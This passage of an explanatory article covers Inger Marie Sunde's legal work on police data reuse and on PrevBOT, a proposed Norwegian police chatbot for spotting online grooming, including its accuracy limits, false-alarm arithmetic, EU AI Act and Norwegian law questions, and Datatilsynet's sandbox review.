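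Sunde has a better argument from the Norwegian statute's use of the word *opplysninger* ("information"). The word suggests something that someone has learned, which would exclude files nobody has opened. But the rules on intercepted communications use the same word for recordings the police have not yet listened to. The chapter explains this by saying that interception presumes the police are listening as people speak. That is plausible, but it means the word alone cannot settle whether unopened files are included.

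The three authors were also more cautious about EU law than Sunde had been on her own. They inferred from the EU Court's rulings on stored communications data that the directive may allow the police to analyse excess data for another offence at least as serious as the original one. Whether the directive permits using such data for intelligence remained unclear and disputed.

Meanwhile, the police have been making it easier to move data between cases. Norway's Auditor General had criticised them for investing too little in technology, and the police IT unit added more than 100 positions between 2021 and September 2023. The unit is building what the police call a "digital foundation wall", a common system for processing data across districts, cases and purposes.

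## How did she come to write about AI in policing, and what did she argue?

Sunde came to AI through her work on how the police can be present on the internet. In 2019 she wrote a book chapter on online patrols and another on Sweetie, a computer-animated girl that a children's charity had created to expose webcam abuse. In 2020 she called for stronger legal protection against grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for sexual abuse. She and Nina Sunde then proposed a chat-room tool called PrevBOT, short for "crime preventive robot".

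Nina Sunde and Inger Marie Sunde described the police robot in two articles. *Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (2021), with Nina Sunde as first author, covered the theory and the technology. Part II, the legal analysis, followed in December 2022 with Inger Marie Sunde as first author.

### The models for PrevBOT

According to Part I, offenders and children most often make first contact in chat rooms, where parents are not present. One offender can approach hundreds of children. In 2019, for example, a Norwegian court sentenced a 27-year-old man for abusing 270 children over two and a half years. Much of the existing prevention work consisted of teaching children and parents about the dangers. The authors wanted the police to step in before any abuse took place, but an officer can follow only a few conversations at a time and cannot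 see whether "Lisa 12" is really a 12-year-old girl.

They borrowed from two earlier tools. Sweetie 2.0, from the charity Terre des Hommes, was a chatbot that looked like a ten-year-old Filipino girl. In Sweetie's ten weeks online, researchers identified 1,000 potential offenders from 71 countries. They gave the file to Europol, and many arrests and convictions followed.

The other tool, AiBA, estimates the age and gender of people in a conversation from their word choice and how they write. It is meant to warn a child who seems to be talking to an adult posing as a child. AiBA is a commercial spin-off from research at NTNU in Gjøvik, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Algorithms can prevent online abuse* (2022). Its developers planned to build it into gaming platforms. The police would instead use PrevBOT to enter chat rooms like an ordinary user, so they would not need the chat room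 owner's cooperation.

### From a risky room to a risky person

PrevBOT relies on authorship analysis, which infers things about a writer from the text. It can estimate traits such as age and gender, or compare two texts to see whether the same person probably wrote both. The process would go like this:

1. The police choose which open chat rooms PrevBOT enters. It either reads the conversation or takes part, for example as a 13-year-old girl.
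2. PrevBOT estimates whether the room contains sexualised speech and whether both children and adults are present. If so, it flags the room as a possible "Problematic Space", which the police should watch more closely.
3. In a flagged room, it compares the participants' writing with chats by convicted offenders. A match suggests that one of them has returned.
4. If there is no match, it looks for adults who are having sexualised conversations with children, or whose gender differs from their profile. It may flag such a participant as a "Problematic Person".
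5. A police officer decides what to do about it.

The authors chose the term "Problematic Person" because they thought "predator", which is common in the technical literature, reduces people to animals.

The tool looks for false ages and genders because many offenders lie about them. It looks for sexualised speech rather than grooming because the legal definition of grooming is narrow and often hard to meet. None of these signs is reliable enough alone, so PrevBOT would combine them.

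PrevBOT could still miss a lot. Grooming often starts with friendly, non-sexual talk, and offenders commonly ask the child to move to a private channel. If they move before the talk turns sexual, PrevBOT may have nothing to find in the open room. The paper mentions both habits, but also cites research showing that online grooming can progress very quickly.

The officer might send the suspected offender a message saying that he has been chatting with the police, that they have logged his IP address, and that contacting a child for sexual purposes is illegal. The message could also suggest treatment, although the authors acknowledged that the evidence for such programmes was mixed. Anyone who felt unfairly targeted could follow a link to complain. The police would treat a match with a known offender as a lead to investigate, not as evidence of identity.

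The case for these warnings is mainly theoretical and comes from situational crime prevention, which takes the offender's motivation for granted and tries to make offending harder or riskier. A warning may frighten someone who thought he was anonymous, but he could also open a new account and go to another chat room. Logging his IP address may be difficult, since ordinary chat users usually cannot see each other's addresses.

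### How accurate the methods were in 2021

Part I reviewed earlier research to find out whether the technology was good enough. The results varied widely:

| Task | Accuracy | Material or method |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise predatory conversations | Up to 98% | Best of several methods |
| Recognise grooming in Norwegian | 89% | Real chats from criminal investigations |
| Tell adults posing as children from children | 100% | Very small sample, in which all the adults were police officers |
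| Estimate a writer's gender | 68% to 86% | Best results in Arabic, English, Spanish and Portuguese |
| Estimate gender in Skype chats | 72% | Also used typing rhythm |
| Identify the author of a short text | 76% | Combined word choice with pairs of letters |

The perfect score is the least informative because the officers may have overplayed their roles, using more slang, misspellings and emoticons than real children do. Many other studies relied on chats from Perverted-Justice, an American organisation whose adult helpers posed as children online. The authors warned that these chats involved no real children and were not enough to train PrevBOT. PrevBOT would need real chats from criminal cases, in the language of the country using it.

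Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are predatory and that a detector is right 98 per cent of the time on both kinds. It flags 98 predatory conversations and 198 innocent ones, so about two out of three flags are mistakes. If it is right 89 per cent of the time, it flags 89 predatory conversations and 1,089 innocent ones.

Looking for risky rooms first should help. If 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations are predatory, the 98 per cent detector flags 980 correctly and only 180 wrongly. But PrevBOT also has to estimate people's ages to decide whether a room is risky, so mistakes about age affect both stages.

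The German research institute bidt raises a similar objection to the EU's plans for scanning messages. Age is hard to judge even for humans, and a system that misjudges teenagers' ages may classify lawful communication between them as abusive. PrevBOT could make the same mistake if it misclassified one of two flirting 17-year-olds as an adult. An officer would review the flag before sending a warning, but would often have little evidence beyond the same chat.

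A model can also be accurate at sorting people into categories that make no sense. Several research groups had trained models to separate "fantasy-driven" offenders, who want sexual talk online, from "contact-driven" ones, who want to meet the child. A 2018 review found that many offenders did not fit neatly into either group. If the police gave the supposedly fantasy-driven ones lower priority, they might overlook dangerous people. The authors therefore wanted specialists in child abuse to help develop PrevBOT. They also thought the research on the stages of grooming was too uncertain to build into the tool yet. Undark (2025) reports that experts still considered online grooming understudied and that a literature review found only 135 papers on it.

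### The legal case for PrevBOT

In Part II, Sunde and Sunde (2022) concluded that the police could lawfully use PrevBOT. They examined privacy, data protection, police provocation and self-incrimination, and assessed the tool against the EU's draft AI Act. A chatbot posing as a child might provoke someone into an offence he would not otherwise have committed. He might also incriminate himself without knowing he is talking to the police.

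A later judgment supports part of their conclusion. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Helme v. Estonia* (2025), a man had been convicted after explicitly sexual conversations with an undercover officer who posed as a 12-year-old girl in a chat room. The court found no entrapment and no breach of his right to a fair trial, according to ERR News' *Estonian man convicted of sexually enticing a minor loses ECHR appeal*. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reads the judgment as allowing online operations that are narrow, closely monitored and not aimed at random people. PrevBOT would come closer to meeting these conditions if the police established that a room was risky before the bot talked to anyone. But the case involved a human officer, and a bot active in many rooms at once would be harder to monitor closely.

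In *AI-based Law Enforcement Online* (2022), Sunde discussed the draft AI Act at greater length, using PrevBOT as her example. Two committees of the European Parliament had proposed banning predictive policing because they thought it violated human dignity and the presumption of innocence and might lead to discrimination. Sunde accepted that there was much evidence of unfair practices, but said most of the criticism concerned policing in physical places. An officer online often has only a profile and a chat to go on, and cannot see who is a child as an officer on the street can. A blanket ban, she argued, would therefore stop the police from doing something they could not do without AI.

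She divided PrevBOT's work into three functions, with different conditions for each:

- **Finding risky rooms.** This concerns places rather than people, so she thought it was enough to follow the data protection rules that already applied to the police.
- **Estimating age and gender.** A false age does not in itself show that someone is likely to commit a crime. It becomes relevant only if the person is in a risky room and has tried to contact children.
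- **Recognising convicted offenders.** Someone who has served a sentence has the same right as anyone else to be presumed innocent and left in peace. The police must therefore establish that the room is risky before they use this function.

The draft act required two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Sunde thought they should be experts, since other people may share features that are believed to be unique to one person. An officer would also have to decide whether to send a warning or open an investigation, because EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect someone.

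Sunde was less sure which parts of the draft applied to PrevBOT. Estimates of age or identity do not directly predict crime, so some of the proposed bans might not have covered them. But one provision mentioned "past criminal behaviour", which would cover the comparison with convicted offenders. The ban might then stop the police from sending warnings, and it was unclear whether they could still use PrevBOT to find grounds for an investigation.

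The draft restricted real-time biometric identification in physical public places but not online. Sunde treated a person's writing style as biometric data and saw no good reason for the distinction. The EU's data protection authorities had also criticised the distinction, but they wanted to prohibit large-scale identification online as well. Sunde wanted to let member states authorise real-time identification online, as the draft let them do in physical places under strict conditions. She acknowledged that police in a country that authorised it might end up acting against people in a country that did not.

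Critics of the EU's message scanning, such as the campaigner Patrick Breyer in *Chat Control*, object that it is indiscriminate and requires no warrant. PrevBOT would avoid private messages and enter only open rooms that the police had chosen. Sunde concluded that the police could use it "without encroaching on the fundamental rights of citizens". That goes too far, because, as she notes in a footnote, the tool processes the personal data of everyone in a room to find the few who matter. The police may be able to justify this under Article 8, but they would still be interfering with the privacy of people they do not suspect.

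### Datatilsynet's sandbox

The Police University College later took PrevBOT to the regulatory sandbox run by Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, which advises projects there on legal questions. Datatilsynet published the results on 20 March 2024. The College's partner was the University of Agder, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The College wanted to train the tool on chat logs from cases where the courts had found that grooming took place. Investigators had already examined these logs, unlike the data that Sunde did not want the police to reuse. The logs are still sensitive because they include children's messages to the people who groomed them.

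Datatilsynet's *The Norwegian Police University College* treats research and police use as separate legal questions. It explains how the College could lawfully use personal data for the research and considers it ethical to begin, but does not decide whether the police could use the finished tool. Datatilsynet warned that permission to do the research might be of little use if the police could not lawfully use the result, and recommended planning early to assess whether they could. Its advice in the sandbox is not binding and does not count as prior approval.

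The College planned to build PrevBOT on a Tsetlin machine, a fairly new form of machine learning, because its decisions should be easier to explain than those of a neural network. A neural network combines a very large number of numerical weights, which makes it hard to say why it reached a particular answer. A Tsetlin machine learns rules that check whether certain features are present or absent. Each rule votes for or against a category, and the votes decide the result. In a made-up example, one rule might vote for grooming if a message contains a request for a photo and a question about whether the child is alone, but no mention of school. An officer could read the rule and see why PrevBOT had flagged the conversation.

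This kind of explanation makes a mistake easier to find, but the rule can still be wrong. No one had shown that the method would work for PrevBOT. Researchers had demonstrated each of the planned features in neural networks, but the project still had to find out whether a Tsetlin machine could combine them. Datatilsynet was generally hopeful, but its assessment was only theoretical.

Datatilsynet was more worried about how the tool might eventually be used. The College wanted to prevent grooming, but others might press for a tool that collected evidence against offenders. Datatilsynet advised the project to decide early which uses it considered unethical and to design the tool to prevent them. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 2021 and 2022 articles, which already treated a match with a convicted offender as a possible reason to open an investigation. Sunde also pointed out that the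 police cannot promise to limit themselves to prevention, because they may have a duty to investigate what they find.

### PrevBOT and the law in 2026

The Norwegian police do not appear to have put PrevBOT into use. Their 2025 list of research projects does not mention it, but the list is incomplete. It includes two related doctoral projects at the Police University College, one on grooming and its consequences and the other on the legal limits of police crime prevention online.

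The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to NYSBA's *The Impact of the EU AI Act*. The final version is closer to Sunde's position than to the blanket ban she opposed. It prohibits predicting from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime. It allows AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A sexualised message to a child could be such a fact, but PrevBOT's estimate of the sender's age is itself a prediction. The restriction on real-time biometric identification still covers only physical places.

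Norway is outside the EU and has to bring the act into its own law. The government sent out a draft law for consultation in June 2025.

Norwegian rules on developing police technology may also change. On 13 March 2026 the government proposed a bill, *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv* ("Amendments to the Police Databases Act and the Border Act, etc."), on using police data to test and develop information systems. It covers AI, including models that the police train themselves, and would also let the police use information from covert surveillance. Under the government's consultation paper, they could use real personal data only if the purpose would be impossible or disproportionately difficult to achieve with anonymous or synthetic data. The body responsible for the data would have to approve the use, and some projects would require prior discussions with Datatilsynet, the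 Norwegian data protection authority.

PrevBOT has a good argument for meeting the first condition, because it explains why chats without real children were not enough. But permission to train a model would not give the police permission to run it in a chat room. Section 5 of Lovdata's *Police Databases Act* (2010) allows the police to process personal data only when necessary. Outside an individual criminal case, the act also limits whose data they may use to fight crime. One permitted group is people the police have objective grounds to believe commit offences, and most people in a chat room would not belong to it.
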